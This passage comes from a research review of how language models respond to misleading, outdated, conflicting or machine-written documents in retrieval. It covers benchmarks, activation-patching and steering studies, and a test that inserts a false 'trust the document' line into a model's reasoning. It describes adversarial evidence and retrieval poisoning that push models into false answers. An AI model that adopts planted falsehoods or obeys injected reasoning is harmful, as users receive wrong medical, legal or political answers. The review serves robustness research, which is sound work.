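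The labels seem to apply to other models too. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash relabelled some of the posts, their supporting and misleading labels agreed fairly well with GPT-4's (Cohen's kappa of 0.79 and 0.65). So the 36% shows that different models fail on many of the same posts, but not how often a Reddit post misleads a model.

The scoring may also have exaggerated the harm. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 67% to 53% when it received the posts collected for each claim, regardless of label, even though supporting posts outnumber misleading ones. Any reply other than a permitted verdict counted as an error, so a model that sensibly replied that the posts did not settle the question would be marked wrong.

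The individual cases are better evidence of over-trust. In one, a model correctly judged a claim about 2010 to be true, then reversed its verdict after reading a post about the beginning of the COVID-19 pandemic. The post doesn't contradict the claim, as a reader who compared the dates would have noticed. In another, the model treated a Reddit user's opinion that something was "less likely" as a factual refutation.

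Zeng and colleagues also gave 64 of the items to four people, two with doctorate-level expertise in related fields and two who knew little about politics beyond the basics. The non-experts did better with the documents than without them, the experts did well either way, and the models did worse. With so few people and items, this is only a rough comparison. It also favours the people, because posts were labelled misleading when they had fooled a language model. A post that would fool most people but not GPT-4 would be labelled supporting, so the test leaves out many of the mistakes people typically make.

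### Health advice written by people and by machines

Amirshahi, Bigdeli and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Adversarial Evidence*, used questions about treatments from TREC, a long-running series of evaluations of search systems. Twenty-two questions concern COVID-19 and 27 concern general health, such as whether duct tape removes warts. TREC's human assessors had already rated web pages and news articles on each question for correctness, credibility and usefulness. The researchers treated the best-rated documents as helpful and the worst-rated as harmful, and added six kinds of machine-written misinformation from an earlier project.

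Six models answered each question with a single document. The table gives the percentage of answers that agreed with the medical consensus when the question was neutrally worded.

| Document in the input | General health, GPT-4.1 | General health, GPT-5 | COVID-19, GPT-4.1 | COVID-19, GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9 | 81.6 | 86.3 | 86.3 |
| Helpful, written by people | 98.2 | 98.7 | 95.3 | 94.8 |
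| Harmful, written by people | 37.7 | 43.4 | 70.3 | 80.2 |
| Machine-written, least damaging kind | 62.9 | 57.7 | 86.0 | 90.7 |
| Machine-written, most damaging kind | 4.4 | 2.6 | 19.2 | 31.1 |

This is the most direct evidence on whether artificial misinformation can substitute for real misinformation, and it suggests that no single kind can. Three or four of the six machine-written kinds, depending on the subject, did more damage than the human-written pages, and the others did less. A researcher who tested only one kind could have concluded that GPT-4.1 gets nearly two thirds of general health questions right after reading misinformation, or almost none, depending on which kind it was.

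The human-written pages still did a great deal of harm on general health questions, so the failure isn't an artefact of machine-written text. The published intervals understate the uncertainty in these figures because they treat the 175 harmful pages on general health as independent. Those pages cover only 27 questions, and pages on the same question are likely to have similar effects.

Amirshahi and colleagues also varied how the user asked. In one version, the user wrote "My doctor told me that" the treatment works and asked for more information. In another, the user expressed disbelief and asked for agreement. Either assumption could match or contradict the medical consensus, depending on the treatment. With no document, GPT-4.1 answered 25 of the 27 general health questions correctly when the user's assumption was right, 24 when the question was neutral and 18 when the assumption was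 wrong. With harmful human-written pages, it answered 51%, 38% and 33% correctly, respectively.

The researchers say this order holds across models and datasets, but their tables contain exceptions. With helpful pages on COVID-19, GPT-5 scored 86% when the user's assumption was right and 96% when it was wrong. The wording also combines the user's belief with a doctor's authority, so the results don't show which of them affected the answers. *Time Present and Time Past* (2026), a benchmark on regulations that change over time, includes a related test that pairs the relevant clauses with a confident but false premise. The correct clauses came first, yet no model exceeded about 25% accuracy.

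On general health questions with a correct assumption, GPT-4.1 was right only 1.7% of the time when it received the most damaging kind of document alone. Adding a helpful page raised this to 39% when that page came first and 45% when it came second. Accuracy was often 100% when eight of ten passages were helpful, but fell to 4% when eight were of the most damaging kind. The majority passages also came first, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of their number from that of their position.

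In another test, a ranking program chose the ten passages. On average, more than nine of them were machine-written misinformation, and GPT-4.1's accuracy on neutral general health questions was 13%. The collection held six machine-written false documents for every helpful one, so more than three quarters of it was machine-written misinformation before ranking. Few real collections contain that much, though the researchers present the test as close to conventional retrieval.

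### Advice that used to be right

Unlike a misleading post or an altered source, an outdated document has an honest author and authentic text. It may have been the best source available when it appeared, and it supports a wrong answer only because the question concerns a different date.

*Stale-Document Poisoning* (Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger, 2026) collects 317 cases from official sources in which a recommendation or rule was later reversed: 87 in medicine, 100 in law, 60 in software and 70 in the policies of online platforms. For example, doctors used to prescribe beta-blockers routinely after a heart attack even when the heart still pumped normally, but later guidance withdrew that advice. In 2024, the US Supreme Court overruled the *Chevron* doctrine, under which courts had deferred to federal agencies for four decades. The models read only a one-line statement of the old recommendation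 with its year, not the original page, so the content is authentic but most of the surrounding text is missing.

The table shows how often, in percent, a model gave up a correct closed-book answer after reading the old recommendation. These rates are for prompts that told the model to follow the document if it conflicted with prior knowledge.

| Model | Medicine | Law | Software | Platform policy |
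|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 76 | 62 | 35 | 54 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 85 | 61 | 25 | 41 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 66 | 20 | 29 | 42 |
| Llama-3.1 70B | 91 | 35 | 17 | 41 |

As with the Strict instruction in RAG-Stress, these rates partly measure how readily the models follow instructions. Ahmed and colleagues also used prompts that introduced the statement only as documentation from a given year, without an instruction to follow the document. With these prompts, Llama-3.1 8B abandoned 30% of the medical answers it had gotten right without documents, and Qwen2.5 7B abandoned 37%. With the instruction, the rates rose to 66% and 75%.

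As a comparison, Ahmed and colleagues replaced each outdated medical statement with the current one and instructed the models to follow it. No correct answer became wrong, and the models corrected 97% to 100% of their wrong ones. The researchers conclude that the models can use documents but follow them unselectively. However, the override rate covers questions that a model had initially answered correctly, while the correction rate covers those it had initially answered wrongly.

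### What a date can tell a model

In a second experiment, Ahmed and colleagues kept the old statement and changed only the date of the question. They used 50 reversals whose official sources show when the earlier rule stopped applying. For each reversal, every model chose between the old and new answers twice, once for a date when the old rule was in force and once for a date after it had ended. A model that always chose correctly would pick the old answer every time for the earlier date and never for the later one, a difference of 100 percentage points.

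With dates alone, the difference was 4 to 14 points across the four models. When the prompt also stated when the old rule stopped applying, the difference rose to 94 to 100 points for the two large models and 18 to 42 points for the small ones.

Ahmed and colleagues interpret this as a gap between having information about time and using it. But in the first condition, the prompt did not say when the rule stopped applying. As *NuggetIndex* (2026) points out, a document from 2018 may state a fact that remains true until 2022, so its date doesn't show whether the fact still holds. A model given only the dates of the document and the question has to remember that the rule changed, and when. If the prompt includes the end date, the model only has to compare it with the date of the question. The experiment shows that large models can make this comparison, but not how well they could recognise an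 outdated document without the end date.

A further test suggests that the models would not identify outdated statements well. Ahmed and colleagues asked them to judge 87 outdated medical statements and 87 current ones. Llama-3.1 8B correctly labelled all the outdated statements as superseded, but it also gave that label to 39 of the current ones. Qwen2.5 7B usually answered that it was uncertain.

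Search programs have difficulty telling current documents from outdated ones. *Self-Aware Vector Embeddings for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) explains that if a company changes a deadline in its policy from 30 days to 60, both versions match a question about the deadline almost equally well. The paper cites an earlier system that tracked document versions and answered 90% of questions about them correctly, compared with 58% for ordinary retrieval. Ahmed and colleagues tried the simpler remedy of ranking newer documents higher. This reduced harmful overrides by 5 to 10 points when dates were accurate, but it helped little when dates were missing, and wrong dates could push the outdated document to the top.

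### When the current law is the wrong law

Preferring the newest document fails when someone asks about the past. The standard French corporate tax rate was 33⅓% in 2018 and has been 25% since 2022. A system that searches only the current tax code would give the wrong rate to someone disputing a 2018 tax bill, even though its source is official and up to date.

*Temporal Misgrounding in Legal RAG* (Cymbler, Guez and Fabre, 2026) uses 32,436 versions of articles from French tax law, dating from 1938 to changes that take effect in 2031. Its 209 questions, which a tax professional checked, ask for exact figures that applied on a given date. Eleven models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, averaged 3.0% correct with no documents and 2.7% when given the current version of the right article. The models averaged 98.3% when a search program found articles and selected the version in force on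 the date in question.

The test's design largely explains the two low scores. The researchers kept only questions that no model had answered correctly from memory in four attempts, and the current text lacks the right figure for 208 of the 209. Because the models had almost no correct answers to begin with, the benchmark cannot measure harmful override. The researchers also attribute every error with the current code to models substituting today's law for the earlier version, but they infer this from which version was retrieved, and some models may instead have declined to answer.

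When Cymbler and colleagues supplied the right version of the right article, accuracy was 99.1%, so evidence neglect was very rare on these questions. The failure with the current code came from the search step, which could return only one version.

### Several pages that disagree

In *Open Domain Question Answering with Conflicting Contexts*, Liu, Ning and colleagues (2024) retrieved up to ten Google results for each of about 1,500 questions that an earlier project had classified as unambiguous. For about a quarter of the questions, human readers found that different results supported different answers. For example, the results for the release date of Kendrick Lamar's first album pointed to 2003, 2011 and the end of the 2010s.

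Three models did worse on questions whose search results conflicted. GPT-4o's answers exactly matched the reference answer 43% of the time with conflicting results and 54% without. The figures were 36% and 53% for Claude 3 Sonnet, and 43% and 52% for Microsoft's Phi-3. All three models are now old. The conflicts may not have caused the lower scores, because the two groups contain different questions, and those on which web pages disagree may be harder. Closed-book scores for both groups would have helped to check this.

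People who chose between the conflicting answers most often said they went with the majority. They also considered whether a source seemed trustworthy and whether an answer fitted what they already knew, but they seldom relied on the date. But only 29% of the conflicts had an answer that at least half the results supported. Telling the models to follow the majority raised Phi-3's score on these questions by 2.4 points and Claude's by 1.9, and lowered GPT-4o's by 1.9.

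Liu and colleagues also trained Phi-3 to identify and ignore "perturbed" passages, a method other researchers had developed for artificially altered text. This lowered its accuracy from 49.6% to 46.3%. They suggest the reason is that natural conflicts don't resemble text with a few swapped names. They may be right, but the trained model also did slightly worse on a set of pages with swapped names, so the method may just have worked badly.

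### Irrelevant text and false text

Much of what a search returns is irrelevant to the question. In *BELIEFRAG*, Pu (2026) compared the effects of irrelevant and false passages using OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b. When irrelevant passages replaced 80% of the retrieved text, a basic system that searched once answered 80% of questions correctly. Pu's system, which can discard weak passages and search again, answered 87% correctly, three points below its score with clean text.

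Plausible false passages caused more trouble. Pu's system gave the false answer on 25% of questions and the true one on only 30%, while the simpler systems gave the false answer on 35% to 41%. This fits the idea that a model can ignore text with no answer more easily than text with a wrong one. The two tests may have left different amounts of true evidence in the input, though, which could explain some of the difference.

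A smaller experiment shows that irrelevant or incomplete text can also do harm. In *Evaluating RAG Reliability under Clean, Misleading, and Mixed Retrieval*, Yigit-Sert (2026) started with questions about common misconceptions that GPT-4o and Llama-3.1 8B had answered correctly without documents. Each model then read three passages, which were either Wikipedia excerpts or machine-written falsehoods. The table gives the percentage of correct answers that each model lost after reading them.

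| Passages | GPT-4o | Llama-3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Three from Wikipedia | 37.8 | 41.7 |
| Two from Wikipedia, one false | 41.9 | 47.9 |
| One from Wikipedia, two false | 45.9 | 58.3 |
| Three false | 56.8 | 56.3 |

The last row shows that more than half of the correct answers were lost with misinformation, but the first shows that GPT-4o lost two thirds as many with passages that were supposed to be accurate. Yigit-Sert selected these passages automatically, by matching words in the question and the right answer, and did not check that each one contained that answer. Incomplete passages or answers that vary from run to run could explain these losses. In either case, the false passages account for only about 19 points of GPT-4o's loss and 15 of Llama's.

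### What realism costs

An experimenter who edits a passage knows what changed and that the new claim is false. Researchers who collect existing documents have to establish both, and they can't always do it.

Models may have seen a test's claims or documents during training, and this problem is the hardest to remove. The models in RAGuard, for example, may have learned PolitiFact's verdicts, the Reddit posts or both. Amirshahi and colleagues found that models resisted misinformation about COVID-19 better than misinformation about general health, and they suggest that developers trained models more carefully on the pandemic. But the COVID-19 documents were news articles and the others were ordinary web pages, so the type of document may also have contributed to the difference.

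A model has probably seen outdated advice many times in training, perhaps more often than the advice that replaced it. When a document from 2015 changes the model's answer, it may be reinforcing the old advice the model already learned as much as overriding the new advice. Testing models with an invented recommendation of the same form would help separate these effects. If models adopted it much less often than the genuine old advice, memory would be part of the cause.

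Labels are also harder to agree on. An expert who checked 50 of Liu and colleagues' questions agreed only moderately with the original readers about which ones had conflicting results (a kappa of 0.62). For Ahmed and colleagues, two people classified 200 answers as current, superseded or unclear. They agreed on 76%, and a third person decided the rest. A political claim can be literally true and still give a false impression, so PolitiFact has ratings between true and false. RAGuard avoids this difficulty by leaving such claims out.

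Finally, a real misleading page usually has no accurate version that is otherwise identical. If a model goes wrong after reading a Reddit post, the cause could therefore be the post's false implication, its confident tone or its length. Researchers could create a matching version by correcting only the misleading part of a real post, which is the reverse of how most experiments work. Among existing tests, the 50 reversals with changing dates come closest to this, because only the question's date changes while the evidence stays the same. But these tests use one-line guideline summaries, which lack the surrounding text that might have shown a careful reader the guideline's age.

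## Experiments on the model's internals and on its written reasoning

To explain why a model followed a false document, a researcher has to show which part of its computation turned the false statement into the answer. Outputs alone don't show this, because different computations can produce the same words. A model that gives the foil probably took it from the text, but it might have done so by treating the source as credible, copying the nearest name of the right type, or reading the sentence as the premise of a puzzle. A warning about the source could help in the first case and do nothing in the second. Researchers have tried to tell such cases apart by editing the internal values of open models and by altering the reasoning that models write before they answer.

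### How a false capital reaches the answer

A language model holds a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token in its input and updates them in a series of layers. Most layers contain attention heads and feed-forward blocks, or MLPs. Attention heads copy information from earlier tokens to later ones, and each head selects which tokens to copy from in its own way. MLPs then transform the numbers at each token separately, and earlier research links MLPs to stored facts. The model converts the last token's final numbers into a score for every possible next token.

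Suppose the prompt states that the capital of Poland is London and then asks for the capital of Poland. To answer London, the model has to use attention heads to move information from the token "London" to the end of the prompt. Attention heads also help it answer Warsaw, which requires connecting "Poland" with a fact learned in training. *Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) describes two heads that move a country's name to the final position when the model has to name that country's capital.

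Activation patching tests which components matter. The researcher runs the model on two prompts that differ only in the city, Warsaw or London, and records the activations. Then the researcher repeats one run, replacing the output of a single component with its output from the other run. Farahani and Johansson (2024), in *Deciphering the Interplay of Parametric and Non-parametric Memory in Retrieval-augmented Language Models*, measure the result as

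Y = log [P(foil) / P(true answer)]

which is positive when the model favours the foil. The numbers in this example are made up.

| Run | Y | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt with Warsaw | −4 | Warsaw |
| Prompt with London | +3 | London |
| Prompt with Warsaw, head A's output from the London run | +1 | London |
| Prompt with Warsaw, head B's output from the London run | −4 | Warsaw |
| Prompt with London, head A's output from the Warsaw run | +2 | London |

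Changing the city raises Y by 7, which is the total effect. Patching head A alone raises Y by 5, which is the indirect effect through that head, while patching head B has no effect. Dividing an effect among components in this way is called causal mediation analysis.

Head A is sufficient to produce the false answer but not necessary. In the last row, the model still answers London without head A's contribution, presumably because other heads carry the same information. A researcher who ran only the experiment in the third row might wrongly expect disabling head A to prevent the false answer.

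*What Survives When Activation Steering Is Used as Memory* (2026) reports a real case of this kind involving personal facts, such as the name of the user's dog. In two models with about 2 billion parameters or fewer, patching the position of the stated name transferred the whole effect until the late layers, while patching the subject of the question transferred none. In one of the models, the experimenters stopped the final token from attending to the name. This removed 59% of the benefit of having the fact in the prompt, but only when they blocked attention in the last five layers. The rest of the information had reached the answer through tokens in between.

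### Heads that favour memory or the document

The Poland prompt comes from *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models* (Yu, Merullo and Pavlick, 2023). The paper uses head attribution, which is simpler than patching. It calculates how much each head's output adds directly to the score of one city compared with the other. This needs only one run per prompt, but it misses effects that pass through later components.

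In Pythia-1.4B, which has 384 attention heads, researchers found a "memory head" that favoured a country's true capital and an "in-context head" that favoured a false one. They multiplied the memory head's contribution by −0.7 and tested the model on nearly 63,000 pairs of countries and false capitals. The share of answers with the false capital rose from 26% to 86.2%, and the share with the true one fell from 43% to 4%.

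So a change to one head can control the answer to this question. The head's normal role is less clear. A negative multiplier reverses the head's contribution instead of removing it, which puts the model in a state it might never reach on its own. The share of replies naming the true capital fell by only 39 points while the share naming the false one rose by 60, so at least a third of that rise came from replies that had previously named neither city.

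The head's role was also narrow. It favoured geographical words in general, and when Yu and colleagues applied the same edit to CounterFact, a collection of facts on many subjects, the model gave fewer remembered answers, fewer answers from the prompt and more invalid ones. The name "memory head" is therefore reasonable for questions about capitals, but the head does not generally control whether the model answers from memory or from documents.

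Getting the model to answer from memory again was harder. Strengthening the memory head raised the share of true capitals only from 43% to 50%. Farahani, Penzkofer and Johansson (2026) found a similar asymmetry in *To Copy or Not to Copy* using steering, which adds a chosen set of numbers to the activations. They took the average difference between activations for sentences that made a false claim about the subject of a question and sentences that mentioned the same false answer in an unrelated remark. To restore remembered answers, they had to add 30 times this difference at the position of the false answer, while 3 times the difference in the opposite direction was enough to induce copying.

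With the larger multiplier, two 2-billion-parameter models went from giving almost no remembered answers on PopQA to giving them 66% and about 74% of the time. But the instructions had told the models to copy the answer if it was in the context, so some of the resistance may have come from them. With a multiplier of 100, the models' text collapsed.

### A relevance check before copying

In an earlier study, Farahani and Johansson examined ATLAS, a model trained together with a search program. The model's answers to "What is the capital of Sweden?" changed with small differences in the sentence accompanying the question.

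| Claim made by the sentence in the context | Answer | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Sweden made Stockholm its official capital in 1634 | Stockholm | 0.84 |
| Sweden made Milan its official capital in 1634 | Milan | 0.95 |
| Milan has been "the capital" since that year (no country named) | Stockholm | 0.51 |
| People in Sweden have known Milan well since that year | Milan | 0.98 |
| Italy made Milan its official capital in 1634 | Stockholm | 0.64 |

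Milan isn't the capital of anything in the fourth sentence, yet ATLAS's confidence in Milan was higher than when the text stated the falsehood. In these few examples, the word "Sweden" affected that confidence more than the claim did.

To find out how this happens, Farahani and Johansson first swapped the true answer for a false one and restored activations at different positions. The false answer's tokens accounted for nearly all the effect. They then left the false answer in place and added noise to the words that named the subject or the relation, such as "Sweden" or "capital". These words mattered most in the early layers, and the answer's tokens mattered later. The researchers conclude that ATLAS first determines whether a text is relevant and then copies the answer from it.

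The two steps could plausibly explain how a model can follow an altered document without weighing its reliability, since a forged page can still be relevant. The result also held when ATLAS retrieved the pages itself, which is a more realistic test than most work of this kind uses. But the researchers kept only questions that ATLAS could answer both with and without a document. They also warn that ordinary language models, which unlike ATLAS are not trained with a search program, may not work this way.

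Monea, Peyrard and colleagues (2023), in *A Glitch in the Matrix?*, reached a different conclusion about where copying happens. They built Fakepedia, a collection of machine-written paragraphs that support false claims, such as the Eiffel Tower being in Rome, and had models choose between the true answer and the paragraph's answer. Mistral 7B chose the paragraph's answer 90% of the time. GPT-4 Turbo chose it 1% of the time, or 28% when told to rely only on the text. GPT-4 Turbo's result looks very different from Xie and colleagues' finding that models usually follow fluent false passages. One possible reason is that Fakepedia covers facts familiar enough for the much older GPT-2 XL to recall, and some of its falsehoods are absurd.

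To test the models' internals, Monea and colleagues replaced the subject's name with meaningless tokens and then restored the original activations one position at a time. In GPT-2 XL and Llama-2 7B, restoring the feed-forward blocks' activations at the last token of the name had a large effect when the model answered from memory. No component stood out when the model answered from the paragraph, so the researchers infer that the process of using a document is distributed across the model.

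That inference is weak because they restored all layers at once at each position, so they could not have isolated a single head or layer. They also hid the subject, which should disrupt memory more than copying because the false answer was still in the text. The experiments on ATLAS and on personal facts instead changed the stated answer, and both traced the effect to that answer's position.

Monea and colleagues used 18 such measurements to train a program to recognise whether GPT-2 XL had answered from the paragraph. It was right 92.8% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Such a detector would be most useful when a document and the model's memory agree, because the answer then doesn't show which one it came from. But all 4,000 training and test cases used false paragraphs, where a reader can tell the source from the answer itself.

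### Heads that change roles

If some heads always drew on the model's memory and others always drew on the context, an engineer could control which source the model uses by removing one group. *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict* (2024) proposes a method for this, which uses a form of patching to find both kinds of head in the later layers and then disables those that draw on the unwanted source. The paper acknowledges that the heads may have other functions, so removing them could damage the model.

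Li, Chen and Tong (2025), in *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, showed that the heads' roles are unstable. Their test set, ParaConflict, covers six kinds of fact, including capitals, book authors and company founders. Each false claim appears either as one sentence or in a fluent paragraph with supporting detail. The table shows how the probability of the false answer changed, in percentage points, when they disabled four influential heads one at a time in the small model Gemma.

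| Head disabled (layer, number) | One false sentence | False paragraph |
|---|---|---|
| 8, 0 | +18 | +4 |
| 15, 6 | +16 | +8 |
| 9, 3 | +13 | −17 |
| 13, 5 | +11 | −13 |

All four heads suppressed the false answer when the context was a single sentence, but two of them supported it when the context was a paragraph. Li and colleagues call all four "context heads", although a head whose removal favors the context's answer would normally be called a memory head.

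Disabling several helpful heads together also worked less well than expected. When given a false paragraph, Gemma assigned the true answer a probability of 3%. Disabling the best single component raised this to 12% and disabling the best three raised it to 24%, but disabling ten raised it only to 14%.

Li and colleagues explain this with a simplified two-layer model whose second-layer head has learned both to copy from the context and to recall a stored fact. It copies when the first layer's head supplies the cue for copying and otherwise recalls the fact. Removing the first head therefore turns the second into a memory head. An engineer who removed both heads because they had been classified as context heads would delete the memory as well.

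Their remedy is to run the model twice, saving the outputs of selected heads in an unedited first run and adding scaled versions of them in the second. On false paragraphs, this raised Gemma's average accuracy from 0.2% to 73.4%, compared with 52.7% for a version with a single run. The researchers chose the heads using only four examples, all about capitals, but the method also worked for the other subjects. However, someone has to decide in advance which source the model should follow.

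General damage to a model can also look like a change in a component's role. When Li and colleagues disabled whole attention or feed-forward blocks, almost every removal made the true answer less likely when the prompt contained no conflict and more likely when it contained a false paragraph. An answer that starts at a probability of 3% has little room to fall, so almost any disturbance might raise it. One version of the earlier pruning method did clear damage in Li and colleagues' tests, cutting Gemma's accuracy on book authors from 73.0% to 33.3% when the prompt contained no false statement.

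Fouilhé and colleagues' results support the distinction between sentences and paragraphs. Replacing the single false sentence with a ParaConflict paragraph made all 31 of their models more likely to give the false answer, by a median of 19 points. The researchers also used the logit lens, which converts the activations of intermediate layers into scores as if each layer were the last. The scores of the true and false capitals separated clearly only in the second half of the network. This shows where in the network a preference becomes readable, but not which component produced it.

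One of their results is hard to explain if an attention head simply copies from the most recent matching sentence. Pythia 2.8B followed the false statement 93% of the time when unrelated prose separated it from the question, but only 41% when the same prose came first and the statement was right next to the question.

### Signals that a model contains but may not use

Researchers can often read from a model's activations whether a source sounds authoritative. In *How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?*, Shih, Winnicki and Cao (2026) tested whether that information affects which source the model follows. They told models either that grass is "definitely purple" or that it is purple according to an unverified rumour, then asked what colour grass is.

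They averaged the activations for each wording, using statements that agreed with the model's memory, and subtracted one average from the other. The difference is a direction, a pattern of change in the activations that corresponds to greater authority. Adding four times this difference to the activations for the rumour prompts in Qwen2.5-7B raised the share of false answers from 14% to 76%. This shows that the direction can change the answer, but not that the unedited model relies on it, because the added amount is much larger than the natural difference.

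Shih and colleagues therefore also exchanged the naturally occurring values along this direction between matched prompts, at eight layers. They report that the exchange closed 68% of the gap between the two wordings in Qwen, 56% in Llama and 30% in OLMo, while exchanges along random directions had almost no effect. The formula adds the two changes:

gap closed = [(rise in the rumour prompts) + (fall in the "definitely" prompts)] / original gap

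If the direction accounted for the whole effect of authority, each group would move all the way to the other's starting point and the formula would give 200%. The reported figures therefore mean that an average exchange reproduced between 15% and 34% of the effect. This is good evidence that the models use the direction, but most of the effect must have been produced in other ways.

The direction was also specific to the task. A direction taken from colour questions closed 9% of the gap when applied to questions about what objects are made of, compared with 57% for a direction from the same task. In a test on the geography of countries and states, the activations still distinguished high from low authority almost perfectly, but exchanging values at any single layer barely changed the answers. Adding redundant statements to the geography prompts shrank the effect of authority from 45 to 12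 points for countries and from 49 to 7 for states, although the source's authority could still be read from the activations. A model may therefore not discount a source even when a probe detects "low authority" inside it.

The same caution applies to sparse autoencoders, separate networks that rewrite a model's activations as combinations of a few active features, chosen from thousands. These features are often easier to interpret than the original numbers, and researchers have used them to steer models towards relying on either context or memory. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) points out that a feature's activity alone does not establish that it contributes to the output. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) adds that the features most strongly associated with a behaviour need not have the largest effect when an experimenter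 removes them. A feature that is active whenever a document contradicts memory could be a by-product that later layers do not use.

Gupta and Gupta (2026), in *Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery*, trained small models to follow the context when it contradicts memory. The most effective method was DPO, which uses pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Among answers that matched either the context or memory, DPO raised the share that followed the context from 59% to 96% in Qwen2.5-1.5B. Seven of the eight most influential attention heads, out of 336, were the same before and after training, so training seems to have strengthened existing components more than it created new ones.

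Removing these eight heads reversed the model's preference in 84% of conflict cases but in only 0.8% of cases in a matched recall test, so the heads have a specialised role within this task. However, Gupta and Gupta did not repeat Li and colleagues' comparison of a sentence with a paragraph.

They also found that an edit to the activations can make scores misleading if it changes which questions are counted. This may happen when the edited model gives neither answer, or fails questions it could previously answer from memory. In one of their comparisons, this changed the estimated effect by a factor of four. They recommend fixing the set of questions before the edit and separately reporting replies that match neither answer.

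### From short prompts to real documents

Most of these experiments used open models with fewer than 10 billion parameters. Researchers need access to the activations, which companies don't provide for most of the models behind commercial products. Larger models may have more routes for the same information, so removing one attention head may have less effect.

The prompts are also very short, and usually contain one false statement and no sign of who wrote it. Models can behave very differently when the text is longer. In *From Architecture to Output* (2026), attention-based models with as few as 410 million parameters repeated a planted falsehood at least 94.6% of the time in texts of 31 lines, and at least 93.5% of the time when they had learned the correct fact. Pythia-1.4B gave the false capital only 26% of the time after one sentence. The questions differ, so length may not be the only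 reason for the gap, but an attention head that affects the answer after one sentence may have no effect in a page of text.

Patching activations is also technically difficult with a long document. It works best when two prompts match token by token, so that each activation in one has a counterpart in the other. The EU act with a single changed threshold would suit this method well, but the altered fishing regulation would not, because the rewriting changed its wording and order.

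*Where Knowledge Collides* describes a related difficulty with conflicts inside a model's memory. If the model has learned two contradictory facts about a person, there may be no prompt that produces a clean run to copy activations from. The paper instead copies them from a second model, trained on a version of the data without contradictions. This method could also help with documents on which a model's closed-book answer varies, but only for researchers who can train both models.

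### Written reasoning as evidence

Reading a model's written reasoning doesn't require access to its activations. If a model writes that a document contradicts established history and then rejects the document, it is natural to infer that the contradiction caused the rejection.

Chen and colleagues tested this with Context-Driven Decomposition, a prompt that divides the task into five steps. The model states the answer the document supports, states its own answer, compares the two, identifies the claim that causes any conflict, and resolves the conflict in a final answer. The model has already seen the document when it states its own answer, so that step doesn't replace a closed-book test.

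They gave Gemini 2.5 Flash 2,250 questions with altered documents. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Method | Names swapped | Claims contradicted | Dates changed | Distracting text added | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed-book | 43.7 | 40.7 | 50.0 | 44.4 | 44.7 |
| Standard retrieval prompt | 58.4 | 56.0 | 68.8 | 68.8 | 63.0 |
| Prompt to override claims that conflict with known facts | 79.3 | 75.4 | 70.0 | 69.2 | 73.5 |
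| Five-step decomposition | 88.0 | 83.2 | 71.3 | 69.9 | 78.1 |

Even the altered documents raised average accuracy well above the closed-book score, probably because much of the useful evidence survived the changes. Decomposition gained 15 points over the standard prompt, but a single instruction to override false claims produced about 10 of those points. The remaining benefit of decomposition was largest for swapped names and contradicted claims, where the model can identify one false statement.

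Decomposition raised accuracy by 15.1 points on altered documents but lowered it by 17.7 points on unaltered ones, from 84.9% to 67.2%. It would therefore improve overall accuracy only in a collection where more than about 54% of documents were altered in this way.

The written steps may not have caused the improvement on altered documents. The prompt draws attention to conflicts, which might change the model's answer before it writes anything. Writing more text also gives a model more computation, whatever the text says, but this explanation looks unlikely because a version with five empty steps, such as restating the question, scored only 40.1%. Some of that version's errors, though, may have come from failing to follow the format.

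To test the reasoning directly, Chen and colleagues inserted a false line into it, to the effect that there was no conflict and the model should trust the document completely. They then measured the relative drop in accuracy:

sensitivity = (accuracy before − accuracy after) / accuracy before

With decomposition, the false line reduced Gemini's accuracy from 78.1% to 28.0%, a sensitivity (relative drop) of 64.1%. With ordinary step-by-step reasoning, accuracy fell only from 63.7% to 61.1%, a sensitivity of 4.1%. Decomposition also raised the accuracy of three Claude models by 2.2 to 4.6 points over the standard prompt, but their sensitivity to the false line was between −3% and 7%. The written steps therefore had a strong effect on the answer only in Gemini.

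Even Gemini's result does not isolate the effect of the reasoning. The inserted line contains both a false statement about the conflict and an instruction to trust the document, and Gemini may have just followed the instruction. In another test, the researchers cut the reasoning off after the second step. Accuracy fell to 32.6%, below the closed-book score, so the interruption probably also disrupted the format of the answer.

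Claude's low sensitivity also does not prove that its reasoning had no effect on its answer. A model that had correctly identified a conflict might ignore the inserted line because it contradicted the earlier steps. An experimenter could distinguish these cases by changing a fact in the reasoning without adding any instruction, for example by replacing "Warsaw" with "Prague" as the model's own answer. Chen and colleagues proposed a test of this kind but did not run it.

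*From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) describes a way to connect a model's written reasoning with its internals. The method uses one sparse autoencoder to compare the features active when the model makes a prediction with those active when it writes its reasoning, then removes individual features to test their effect. If removing a shared feature changed both the reasoning and the answer, the reasoning would be much more likely to describe what the model did. Outside researchers couldn't run this test on Gemini or Claude because it requires access to their activations.

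## Tests of products that people use

In most laboratory tests, researchers put the documents into the model's input themselves. Someone testing ChatGPT or Google's AI summaries types a question and sees only the answer and its citations, not the search queries, the company's instructions to the model, or any pages the model read but did not cite. Tests of products are therefore good evidence of what users receive, but they usually reveal little about why an answer was wrong.

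### False stories from China, Iran and Russia

NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes an experiment that the American broadcaster ran with NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news websites. NewsGuard supplied 15 false stories that the three governments, or groups aligned with them, had spread since December 2025. The researchers wrote two questions about each story, a neutral one asking whether the event had happened and a leading one that assumed it had. For example, after Russia shelled a historic Ukrainian monastery in June, pro-Kremlin outlets blamed Ukraine, so the leading question was why Ukraine had bombed it.

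In mid-July, NewsGuard asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Meta AI, Grok and Claude the 30 questions, all with web access. NPR collected the first page of results from Google, Bing, DuckDuckGo and the Russian search engine Yandex. It also collected the AI summaries above the results from all of them except Yandex, which rarely produced any.

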